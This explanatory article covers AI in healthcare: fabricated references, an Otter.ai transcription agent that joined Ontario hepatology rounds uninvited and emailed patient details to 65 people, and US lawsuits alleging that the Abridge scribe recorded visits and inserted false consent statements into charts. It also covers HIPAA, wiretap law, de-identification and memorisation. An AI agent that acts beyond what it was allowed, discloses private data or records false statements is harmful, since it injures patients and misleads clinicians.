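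Editors disagree about whether one fake reference in a published paper justifies retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary on the audit that it does. They consider a fabricated reference consistent with research misconduct and think retractions would make authors check more carefully. Citing a nonexistent paper is also hard to defend because nobody can have read it.

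David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that a fake reference amounts to invented data if a review's conclusions depend on it, but not if it only provides background in an introduction. Topaz also prefers correction for papers with one or two incidental fakes, many of which he considers honest mistakes. The publisher PLOS points out that misconduct requires intent, which a university has to investigate.

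Resnik's distinction seems fairer to authors, but it requires more work from journals. An author who didn't check one reference may not have checked the others, so an editor should verify the whole list before accepting a correction. The replacement references need checking too. When Retraction Watch questioned one author about invented references, the author sent a new list of 21 sources, but the reporters could verify only four.

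Even a complete check of this kind wouldn't show that the references support the paper's claims. Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased references to real work a bigger problem than invented ones, and much harder to detect. Such errors are older than chatbots. Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error. Software can confirm within seconds that a paper exists, but someone usually has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

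## A meeting bot that sent out patients' details

Even an accurate summary can harm patients if it reaches the wrong people. On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds to discuss patients with liver disease. A transcription bot joined the call, recorded the doctors discussing seven patients and emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to 65 people. The bot was running on the account of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. The main source on the breach is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the unnamed hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

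### How the bot joined the meeting

The bot came from Otter.ai, a transcription service for meetings of any kind. Once a user gives Otter access to a calendar, it can join the meetings listed there and send the participants a summary without further instructions. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa describes the bot as the physician's AI agent, software that carries out a series of tasks for a user with some autonomy. The agent joined this meeting even though the physician had stopped attending the rounds when he left the hospital.

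Two earlier lapses made this possible. While at the hospital, the physician had used his personal email address in the meeting group, which hospital policy forbade. When he left in June 2023, the hospital deactivated his work email, but his personal address stayed on the invitation list because the organiser never removed it. If he or the organiser had followed the correct procedure, he would have lost the link. The lapses did no known harm until September 2024, when he installed Otter on his own device and it found the link in his personal calendar.

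Nobody stopped the bot during the meeting, and the hospital learned of the recording from the summary email. The leaked details included the patients' names, sex, diagnoses and treatment.

Many of the 65 people on the list were probably colleagues who were allowed to discuss these patients, so the number makes this part of the leak sound worse than it was. When the hospital told recipients to delete the email, 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appear to have left the hospital. Unless they all left after the meeting, the list still included former employees other than the physician.

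The copy held by Otter is more worrying. The hospital told the physician to ask the company to delete it, but he didn't respond, and 13 months after the meeting the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted it.

The hospital notified the patients on 17 December 2024, 12 weeks after the meeting. Two of the seven had died. The hospital sent the letter for one of them to the estate trustee and filed the other in the patient's record because it knew of no trustee.

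### The failed controls and their fixes

The hospital changed several of its rules and systems after the breach, and the commissioner recommended further changes.

| Control | How it failed | Hospital's fix | Commissioner's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work accounts for work meetings | The physician used his personal email address | Revised policy requires hospital credentials | State more clearly that staff must not use personal devices for work |
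| Removing people who leave | The organiser left him on the invitation | Cancelled the invitation that the bot had used | Audit the leaving process so that access to calendar invitations ends immediately |
| Control of who joins | The bot entered through the meeting link | Staff must check the participant list and remove bots | Enforce a meeting lobby, where the host approves each participant |
| Approved tools only | The hospital had not approved Otter | Blocked Otter and DeepSeek on site, and banned unapproved AI tools in its policy | Follow the commissioner's guidance on governing AI scribes |
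| Privacy training | The physician's training in 2021 and 2022 did not cover AI | New training on AI tools, starting in June 2025 | Use this breach as an example |
| Deleting leaked data | The hospital relied on the physician to contact Otter | None reported | Contact Otter directly, and require this in future breaches |

Removing former staff from invitations would have prevented this breach. A meeting lobby probably would have too, but a lobby works only if the host checks the names, and a host admitting dozens of people might let in a bot with a former colleague's name.

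Blocking Otter on the hospital's network would have made no difference, because the physician was elsewhere and the bot joined through an ordinary meeting link. Such a block can stop current staff from opening these tools at their desks, but not from using them on a phone with its own data connection.

The gap in the physician's training was probably not the main cause. He had already broken a rule about email that had nothing to do with AI, and the hospital can't train someone who no longer works there. The new course is more useful for current staff. It warns them that entering patients' details into an unapproved tool is a privacy breach, with fines of up to $200,000 for an individual and $1 million for an organisation.

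The commissioner asked the hospital to report on its progress by 27 January 2026. The next day, the commissioner's office released general guidance for healthcare organisations that develop, buy or use AI scribes, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*.

### What happens to text in a public chatbot

The letter describes the recording as inadvertent. Other clinicians deliberately enter text about patients into public chatbots, for example to turn rough notes into a referral letter. This sends the text to the company's servers, and how the company handles it depends on the type of account.

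OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT is further trained on people's conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this default applies to personal accounts on the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans. Opting out covers only new conversations, so a doctor who opts out today doesn't withdraw letters they entered last month.

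People may also read the text. OpenAI lets authorised staff view consumers' conversations for purposes that include user support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. The company limits and logs this access and doesn't sell the data. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

A hacker, or anyone with the doctor's password, could open and read a stored conversation. A model trained on the conversation doesn't keep a readable copy of it, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't undo the training.

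In *ChatGPT for clinical notes*, Pickett (2025) points out that a clinic's address and an appointment time can identify a patient even without a name. Pickett, a legal adviser at the Australian medical insurer Avant, tells doctors never to enter any patient information into a general-purpose tool, even if they think they have de-identified it. Ontario's law is less absolute. Scassa explains that it requires the removal of names, numbers and anything else that could foreseeably identify the patient in combination with other information. This is hardest for patients with rare diseases, whose cases are among those doctors most want to discuss with a chatbot.

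### How a contracted version differs

A hospital can often use the same language model under different terms. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal chatbot that Boston Children's Hospital launched in late 2023. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft signed a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires of companies that handle patients' information for a hospital. Staff could reach the chatbot only through the hospital's private network.

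The chatbot sent patients' details to the model as typed, over an encrypted connection, and Microsoft's service did not keep them. The hospital stored the conversations in its own encrypted database and logged who had used the system. It could therefore find out what anyone who misused the chatbot had entered, whereas the Ontario hospital had to ask a former employee to contact Otter.

UW Health in Wisconsin used GPT-4 in its electronic health record to draft replies to patients. According to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, OpenAI did not receive or store patients' information, use it for training, or have people review it.

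These protections come from the contract and the technical design, so a product sold for clinical use doesn't necessarily have them. Pickett advises doctors to ask a scribe's vendor whether it keeps data, for how long and in which country, and whether it trains models on the data. A business account that excludes data from training by default still needs terms that cover health information. Even a good contract doesn't establish that patients agreed to be recorded, which is the issue in several American lawsuits.

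### How many clinicians use unapproved tools

In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, commissioned a survey of 518 US healthcare workers, half of them administrators. Forty percent had come across an unapproved AI tool at work, and 17% admitted to using one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The true figures may be higher, because some people won't admit to breaking their employer's rules.

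According to Wolters Kluwer, 45% of those who had used an unapproved tool said their main reason was a faster workflow, and 24% said it was better functionality. These percentages are based on at most 88 people.

In summer 2025, the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, surveyed 2,108 GPs in Britain with their professional body. Fisher (2025), in *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?*, reports that 28% used AI in their clinical work: 13% used only tools supplied by their practice, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the users had at least one tool that their practice had not supplied. Some of these tools may be secure, but the practice may not have checked them.

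Public chatbots are also common in some hospitals. Early in 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at a large Romanian hospital for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). Of these, 44% used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral and discharge letters. Only about one in five respondents knew of any guidance from the hospital. Among the regular users, 30% worried about confidentiality, compared with 66% of the others. The regular users may know more about how the tools handle data, or they may have stopped thinking about it.

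None of these surveys shows how many clinicians enter details that could identify a patient. Stoiacovici and colleagues did not ask about this, although it is hard to draft a useful discharge letter without giving the chatbot most of the details of the patient's case.

Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026*, which covers healthcare organisations that use the company's security products, provides some indirect evidence. Legally protected information, such as patients' records, accounted for 89% of these organisations' data-policy violations involving generative AI, compared with 31% across all industries. Staff are clearly sending sensitive data to these tools, or at least trying to. But the 89% is a share of violations, so it doesn't show how many people were responsible.

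Doctors' own explanations help explain why the practice persists. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from 357 Swedish doctors who used AI at work. Some used ChatGPT for a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis. One entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand. Others were curious. They answered in the winter of 2023–24, when fewer hospitals offered an approved alternative, so doctors now may be acting more out of convenience and less for lack of another tool.

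### Bans and approved alternatives

There is little evidence that a ban works by itself. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) found that 25% of 1,005 British GPs used generative AI in January 2025. Only 35 of the GPs said that their employer had prohibited it, and they were more likely to use it than GPs whose employer had not (p = 0.015). This doesn't mean that bans encourage use. Employers may have introduced bans because staff were already using the tools, and a GP who uses ChatGPT is more likely to know about a rule against it.

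Petersson and colleagues argue that a ban alone is unlikely to work, because doctors see an immediate benefit for their patients, while the risks fall mostly on the organisation and take longer to appear. This is plausible, but they didn't compare workplaces with and without a ban.

The best evidence for approved tools comes from Netskope's usage records. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of healthcare users with personal AI accounts fell from 82% to 32%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 12% to 56%. The share who switched between the two kinds rose from 5% to 10%. The three shares add up to almost 100% in both periods, so they probably don't overlap. If so, about 42% of users were still using a personal account at the end of the year.

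This is a large shift in the right direction, but the approved tools may not have caused all of it. Many of the same organisations also blocked particular AI applications. Netskope's customers have paid for security software, so they may be stricter than other hospitals. Some staff may have switched to using their personal chatbot on a phone that the software doesn't monitor.

Offering an approved tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it. At Boston Children's, 2,149 of about 15,800 employees requested access in the first 14 months, and 1,134 of them, or 7% of all staff, used the chatbot at least once. Of the 142 non-users and brief users who explained why, 51% said they hadn't had time to explore it and 22% couldn't work out how to use it. The chatbot couldn't search the internet, had a monthly limit on use and received new models months after the public did. Rader and colleagues didn't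 measure use of public chatbots, so we can't tell from their study whether the internal one replaced them.

Two members of the Boston team, Rader and Brownstein (2026), go further in their commentary *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, arguing that hospitals need to provide approved tools quickly and also earn the trust of patients and staff. As a warning, they cite the English health service's data platform, built by the American company Palantir. About 60,000 patients withdrew their records from uses like this over four months in 2026, even though the health service reported operational gains.

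A reasonable policy is to ban entering patients' details into public chatbots and to provide an approved chatbot that is nearly as good. Busy clinicians need the ban so that they don't have to guess what they may enter, and the alternative so that they don't have to give up something that saves them time. Scassa warns that some would still choose the tool they know from home.

A hospital could test how much an approved tool reduces the use of public chatbots by giving it to randomly chosen departments first and comparing them with the departments still waiting. The hospital would need an anonymous survey as well as network records, because the records would miss what staff typed into their own phones.

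## Lawsuits over recorded consultations in the United States

Patients also object to recordings made with scribes that their hospital chose and paid for. Since November 2025, patients have sued at least five American health systems over their use of Abridge, the scribe used in the Wisconsin trial. The descriptions of the hospitals' conduct below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

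### Sharp HealthCare in California

Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July 2025 at a San Diego clinic run by Sharp HealthCare. He learned from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded it, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. He sued in a California state court that November and wants to represent other patients too. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 people after it adopted the AI tool Abridge in April 2025.

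Saucedo alleges that nobody told him about the recording or let him refuse, and that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. According to his notes, he "consented", which he denies. He also alleges that Abridge inserted such statements into charts automatically (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He says the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when he complained.

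The false statement of consent may be the most serious of these allegations. Such a statement is useful if the doctor adds it after asking the patient, but if software adds it to every note, whether or not anyone asked, the hospital can't use it as evidence of consent.

Sharp has said it can't comment on pending litigation. Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. This suggests that Abridge expected doctors to ask, but doesn't show whether Sharp's doctors did. The case against Sharp was still open in April 2026, when three patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, on similar grounds.

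### Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania

A proposed class action in Pittsburgh accuses Allegheny Health Network of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law by recording patients with Abridge. O'Brien (2026) reported the suit in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* on 5 November 2026, soon after the plaintiffs filed it. He also lists doctor-patient confidentiality, emotional distress and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) as issues in the case.

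Allegheny has 14 hospitals and belongs to Highmark Health, which also owns a health insurer. When the rollout began in August 2025, the trade outlet HLTH (2025) described the software as recording conversations "with patient consent". If doctors asked every patient for consent, that would be a strong defence, but a description of the product can't establish whether they asked a particular patient.

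Abridge (2025) also announced that it and Highmark planned to use the technology to handle prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it, during the conversation. A patient who agrees to be recorded for the doctor's notes may not expect the conversation to inform an insurer's decision. Faster approval would benefit many patients, but a doctor who asks for consent should mention both uses.

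### Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio

In late November 2026, a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court. According to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), she alleges that the hospital used the AI tool Abridge to record her children's visits without meaningful informed consent. She says nobody told the family before or during the visit that it was recording them.

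The mother also alleges that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. Her two children had received mental health services and other care at the hospital. Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the mother wants damages and an order stopping the hospital from using the software.

Dayton Children's told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The mother alleges that all the hospital's clinics had adopted Abridge by May 2025, but a local report from about that time put its use at around 25% of providers. Both could be true if every clinic had a few users. The difference would affect how many families could join the suit.

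Van Alstin writes that the case has already received class-action status, but WHIO reports only that the mother filed it as a class action. WHIO's version is much more plausible, because judges normally decide whether to certify a class only after months or years of litigation.

### What HIPAA allows

HIPAA lets a hospital share identifiable information without a patient's permission for treatment, payment and its own operations. The hospital may also hire a vendor to help if the vendor signs a business associate agreement. The vendor may then use the information only as the contract and the law allow.

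These rules clearly allow a vendor to use the hospital's data to draft a clinical note. Using the data to train the vendor's next product is harder to justify, because it benefits the vendor and its other customers more than the hospital. But the contract can allow the vendor to de-identify the data first, and HIPAA no longer applies to properly de-identified data.

Dayton's statement that its tools comply with HIPAA could therefore be true even if nobody asked the family for permission. But compliance wouldn't settle the lawsuit, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. The law firm Alston & Bird warns healthcare organisations that HIPAA "is not a complete shield" for this reason. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so their lawyers rely on state confidentiality law and on wiretap laws. Legislators wrote many of the wiretap laws with telephone taps and hidden microphones in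 mind.

### One-party and all-party consent

Under the federal Wiretap Act and the laws of most states, including Ohio, one participant may record a conversation without telling the others. A doctor who switches on a scribe is a participant, so the doctor's consent is normally enough. In California, Pennsylvania and Washington, everyone in a private conversation generally has to agree to the recording.

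"Everyone" can include people who aren't patients. If the woman with the painful knee brought her daughter to a clinic in California, the doctor would need the daughter's agreement too. Alston & Bird advises clinics to check that spouses and caretakers in the room also know about the recording.

The California suit against Sutter and MemorialCare shows how plaintiffs combine these laws. The table lists the main claims and possible payments as the plaintiffs' lawyers describe them in Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026).

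| Law | Conduct it prohibits | Possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Negligently releasing medical information | $1,000 without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |
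| Federal Wiretap Act | Intentionally intercepting a private conversation, unless an exception such as one-party consent applies | Up to $10,000 |

These sums make cases attractive to lawyers even when no patient has lost money. If Sharp recorded 100,000 people once each without consent, payments of $5,000 per person would total $500 million. Alston & Bird notes that plaintiffs used the same statutes to obtain settlements from hospitals over tracking software on their websites. A hospital facing a claim of this size might settle even if it expected to win, so a settlement would be weak evidence that it broke the law.

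The medical confidentiality claim has two weaknesses. California allows a provider to share medical information with companies that process data for it, and a hospital will probably argue that a scribe vendor is such a company. In 2014, in a case against Sutter over a stolen computer, a California appeal court held that patients could not collect the $1,000 without showing that an unauthorised person had viewed their information. Saucedo alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio, but this would not show that anyone listened to his recording.

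### Why training matters in court

One-party consent doesn't protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a plaintiff who used this exception against Granola, a note-taker for online meetings. She argues that Granola's alleged violations of California privacy law and other laws cancel the consent of the customer who switched it on.

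Hospitals can argue that they recorded visits to write notes, not to break the law. This defense seems strong if the vendor only drafts the note. It is weaker if the hospital also agreed to let the vendor use identifiable conversations for the vendor's own purposes, because the plaintiff can argue that unlawful disclosure was one of the purposes of the recording.

Whether a vendor uses conversations for training also affects whether a court treats it as a tool or as a third party. In another case that Bleicher and Landis describe, a woman called a restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. To argue that SoundHound was more than an extension of the restaurant, she cites its privacy policy, under which it uses conversations to improve its services. Plaintiffs could make the same argument against a scribe vendor that reserves a similar right.

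This distinction matters more in Ohio, where a nurse or doctor at Dayton could lawfully agree to the recording, than under California's rule against recording confidential conversations, which covers the recording itself. The mother's case may therefore depend more on her allegation about training than on the secrecy. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 1999 that patients can sue a hospital for disclosing their medical information without authorisation, although the hospital can argue that sending data to a contractor under HIPAA is authorised.

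Federal courts also require a concrete harm before they will hear a case. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a complaint that Google's Gemini could read users' emails and chats, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that it had accessed. They have since filed an amended complaint. Patients who can identify a particular recorded visit are in a stronger position to show such harm.

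Pennsylvania's wiretap law has produced mixed results in cases about hospital websites. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania court dismisses WESCA suit alleging use of analytics tools* (2026) describes a claim that failed for lack of specifics, although the plaintiffs said the site had passed on their searches about diagnoses and symptoms. In July, another judge let most of a similar case proceed, according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. Neither case involved a scribe, so they are only a rough guide to the Allegheny suit's outcome.

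The Sutter case might not stay in federal court. The plaintiffs filed it there under a law on large class actions, which requires at least one class member to be from a different state than a defendant. All three named plaintiffs and all the named defendants are Californian. The federal wiretap claim could keep the case in federal court anyway. If that claim failed because the doctors had consented, the judge could leave the patients to pursue the California claims in state court.

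### A patient who wanted the recording

Unlike Saucedo, Gail Renee Raphael, a patient in Washington State, asked for the recording of her appointment. An AI scribe had made it in March 2026 during a telehealth visit, her last appointment with her primary care doctor, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. In August, a Washington judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that she had no right to it.

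The judge reasoned that the audio served an administrative purpose and was similar to handwritten notes. The American Medical Association, which supported the clinic, called the decision one of the first of its kind in the country. Courts in other states don't have to follow it.

The comparison with handwritten notes has some merit. A doctor who jots "knee, 3 wks, worse on stairs" on scrap paper and throws it away after writing the official note hasn't destroyed part of the patient's record. If every intermediate file belonged to the record, clinics would have to store and protect thousands of hours of audio, and some would probably stop using scribes.

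But jottings contain only what the doctor chose to write down, while a recording contains everything said aloud and can show that the patient mentioned a drug the note leaves out. The ruling also has an odd result in states that require all parties to consent to recording. A patient there can refuse to let the clinic record, but can't obtain the recording after agreeing to it.

### Deleting the audio

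Saucedo says Sharp told him the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion. Deleting recordings this soon limits what hackers could steal in a breach and what an employee, an insurer or an opposing lawyer in a divorce could obtain later.

The lack of a recording becomes a problem when somebody disputes the note. Suppose the woman with the knee problem opens her record six weeks after the visit and finds no mention that she stopped her blood-pressure tablets. She remembers telling the doctor, but the doctor has seen several hundred patients since. Without the recording, nobody can tell whether the scribe omitted the fact, the doctor deleted it or she never said it.

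Keeping the scribe's unedited draft would only partly help, because nobody could check the draft against the conversation. A hospital that wants to measure its scribe's error rate has the same problem, because reviewers need the audio or at least a transcript. But they can't tell from a transcript alone that the speech recognition misheard a drug name.

The recording may not show whether the patient agreed to it. In a state that requires everyone's consent to record, the doctor should ask before switching on the scribe, so the question and answer aren't recorded. Asking again at the start of the recording would take five seconds and protect both doctor and patient.

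A sensible compromise would be to keep the audio for a fixed period, tell patients when it will be deleted, and let them ask before then for a correction or for the audio to be kept longer. The hospital could ask a small number of patients for permission to keep their recordings for quality checks. Once a patient sues, the hospital generally has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, so it needs a way to stop automatic deletion.

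### What de-identification removes

Deleting the audio doesn't help if the vendor has already used it for training. Vendors often respond that they de-identify the data first. Under HIPAA, either an expert must determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the company must remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The identifiers include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, most of the postcode and all dates more precise than a year.

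Voiceprints are also on the list, so the recording is hard to de-identify. A transcript is easier, but a remark such as "I've been hoarse since I sang at the governor's funeral" can identify someone without a name, number or date.

Software that removes identifiers also misses some. Suppose a transcript contains ten of them and the software catches each with a probability of 99%. If the misses are independent, the share of transcripts that still contain at least one is

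1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6%. For 100,000 visits, that would be about 9,600 transcripts. Many of the leftovers would be harmless, such as a common first name, but a vendor that quotes the 99% should also report the share of transcripts with something left in.

Re-identification usually works by matching the remaining details with another source. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard paid $50 for a Washington State hospital dataset that contained no names. She compared it with 81 newspaper stories about people hospitalised after accidents and other incidents, and matched 35 of the stories to exactly one record each. The dataset contained longer postcodes than HIPAA's list allows, so her success rate would probably be lower with properly de-identified records. But transcripts contain far more personal detail than a table of diagnoses, and a language model can search transcripts and news stories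 for matches much faster than a person can.

### How a model can repeat its training text

Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the words that came next in each passage. The model can do this for ordinary sentences by learning general patterns, but it may in effect store the wording of a passage that is unusual or appears many times. One patient's history can appear in the training data dozens of times because clinicians copy old notes into new ones.

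Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Suppose a transcript in the training data has a sentence that begins "I'm the only ferry pilot on the island, and since the diagnosis…". If the model completes the sentence with the speaker's actual illness, it has disclosed that illness, even though the transcript contains no name.

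Models can also reveal memorised text without such a prompt. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and printed training text instead. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 of queries. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and developers have better defences.

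Medical models may be more prone to memorising their training data. In 2025, a team led from Yale tested models adapted to medicine, including some trained further on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale's health system. The team found memorisation in every setting it examined, and more than earlier researchers had reported for general models. Some of the memorised material was useful, such as correctly recalled guidelines, some was meaningless boilerplate, and some was harmful because it contained sensitive clinical content from particular records.

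The risk from a scribe is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. A clinician gives the scribe a conversation and receives a note, with little opportunity to enter the openings of other patients' transcripts. A vendor can also remove duplicate passages before training and test the finished model for memorised text. As reported, the complaint against Dayton alleges that Abridge used children's conversations for its own benefit, but does not allege that its software repeated any of them. Still, if a model has memorised a passage, a patient who later withdraws consent may get only part of what they ask for.

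### Recorded therapy sessions

Mental health visits make all these risks more serious, because patients may talk at length about an affair, an addiction or thoughts of suicide. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports on the use of Abridge in therapy at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that announced its rollout of the tool in 2024. Therapists there must get consent before recording, but several told the reporter that the consent process doesn't cover where Kaiser stores the recordings, how long it keeps them, or who has access.

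The therapists say they can't explain this to patients because Kaiser hasn't told them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, said that when she asked questions, managers assured her that the technology was compliant and that vetting it was somebody else's job. Ligia Pacheco, who provides remote therapy in Southern California, said a supervisor had called it unprofessional for a colleague to raise concerns about AI at work.

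Marcucci-Morris has chosen not to use the scribe, but she considers the pressure on others to use it coercive. As a union steward, she represents colleagues under investigation for late paperwork, and she says managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to avoid further discipline. She also sits on a bargaining committee, so she has a stake in the dispute with Kaiser. Her account still matters for patients' consent, because a therapist who needs the scribe to keep up with paperwork has a reason not to make refusal sound easy.

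Brian Hoberman, chief information officer of Kaiser's medical group, said in a press release that Kaiser had introduced the tool after careful review and testing, and that patients and doctors had received it well. This may be true of most visits but not of therapy.

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, the private notes in which a therapist analyses a session, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. A scribe's draft that goes straight into the main record doesn't qualify, so a therapist who used to put sensitive details only in private notes should check that the draft doesn't include those details.

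### What patients agree to

Nearly all patients agree to a scribe when a doctor asks briefly, as they did in the Wisconsin trial. But researchers at NYU Langone found in 2025 that far fewer were willing to consent when they knew more. Of 103 patients, 81.6% were willing after receiving basic information, compared with 55.3% after they also received details about the AI, data storage and the companies involved.

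This was a small group at one institution, and people answering a researcher's questions may be more cautious than patients who want to get on with their appointment. Even so, a drop of 26 percentage points is large, and it suggests that many patients who say yes in the consulting room are agreeing to the recording being used for note-taking, and would object to some of what happens to it afterwards.

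CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), which California's telehealth resource centre wrote for doctors and clinic staff, offers a short consent script. The doctor tells the patient that the recording is optional and that refusing won't affect their care, asks for permission, and notes the answer in the chart before starting. A long explanation before every visit would use up the time the scribe saves, and most patients wouldn't listen to all of it.

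Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wants patients to give consent separately from other paperwork and to be able to withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said in an article quoted in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026). The script meets part of this standard because the doctor asks at each visit, but patients also need to know how to stop the recording partway through.

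Clinics could ask patients separately for permission to record the visit to write the note and for permission to let the vendor use the data to improve its products. Vendors would lose some training data, and the patients who agreed might not be typical, which could make the software worse for groups that refuse more often. Those drawbacks matter, but if nearly half of patients would refuse once they understood the arrangement, a vendor can't fairly treat a quick yes to note-taking as permission for training.

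Hospitals can also check whether their clinicians are asking patients for permission to record. The software should make it as easy to enter a refusal as an agreement, and should never fill in either by default. If a clinic logs thousands of visits without a single refusal, it should find out whether its clinicians are asking, although every patient may have agreed.

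## England and the European Union: when a scribe counts as a medical device

The Californian patients say they never gave explicit consent. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, says clinics don't need it to use a scribe for a patient's own care but must be open about the recording, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Clinics should explain the scribe beforehand so that patients can object.

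The main dispute in England has been whether a scribe is a medical device. If it is, the maker has legal duties to monitor the product and report serious incidents. In 2025, NHS England treated scribes as devices if they summarised consultations. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces device law in Britain, announced that scribes intended only to transcribe and summarise are not devices, although the law had not changed.

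### What a hospital or practice needs before use

In its first guidance on scribes, from April 2025, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and assess the risks to patients' data, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The current version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (July 2026), keeps these tasks.

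| Requirement | Who is responsible | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Device status | Maker, with a check by the buyer | Deciding whether device law applies and, if so, complying with it |
| Product safety case (standard DCB0129) | Maker | Showing that the product is safe, whether or not it is a device |
| Local safety case (standard DCB0160) | Hospital or practice | Listing the hazards of using the product there and planning how to control them |
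| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital or practice | Recording what data the scribe uses, on what legal basis, and the risks |
| Training | Hospital or practice | Teaching staff how to use the scribe and why they must check its notes |
| Review of each note | Clinician | Correcting and approving the draft before anyone acts on it |
| Monitoring | Hospital or practice, plus the maker if the product is a device | Auditing notes and reviewing incidents, using data collected independently of the maker |

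For the invented patient who stopped her blood-pressure tablets, the hazard log might include the risk that a scribe fails to record that a drug was stopped and the next doctor then adds a second one. As a control, the doctor could read out the list of medicines at the end of each visit.

These requirements apply even during a pilot, which may last at most four months. The guidance also tells organisations to confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents, but lets them define their own measures of accuracy. Two hospitals could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product, as Fox and colleagues' strict and lenient reviews did about the same notes.

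Small practices struggle with the paperwork. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. Practitioner-level training cost £475 and places were limited. SSLMCs wanted the regional health boards to fund one trained GP to do the work for many practices. This makes sense because most of a product's hazards will be the same in every practice. NHS England tells practices to ask these boards for help, but SSLMCs warned that many boards could not yet provide it consistently.

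The guidance is for organisations and doesn't cover clinicians who use a scribe without their employer's approval. That leaves a large gap in general practice, where many GPs choose their own scribes.

### One scribe in three versions

Under British law, software is a medical device if its intended purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the maker declares in the labelling, instructions and advertising. The table applies this test to three versions of one scribe after the consultation about the painful knee.

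| Version | What it writes | NHS England's position in 2025 | MHRA's position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes | The conversation, word for word | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises | "Stopped blood-pressure tablets two weeks ago because of dizziness" | Device, at least Class I | Not a device |
| Suggests a diagnosis | "Possible osteoarthritis, consider X-ray" | Device, at least Class I | Device, probably Class IIa |

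Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* reports that the 2025 position followed earlier MHRA guidance, which had treated a summariser as a medical device if its summaries went into the patient's record.

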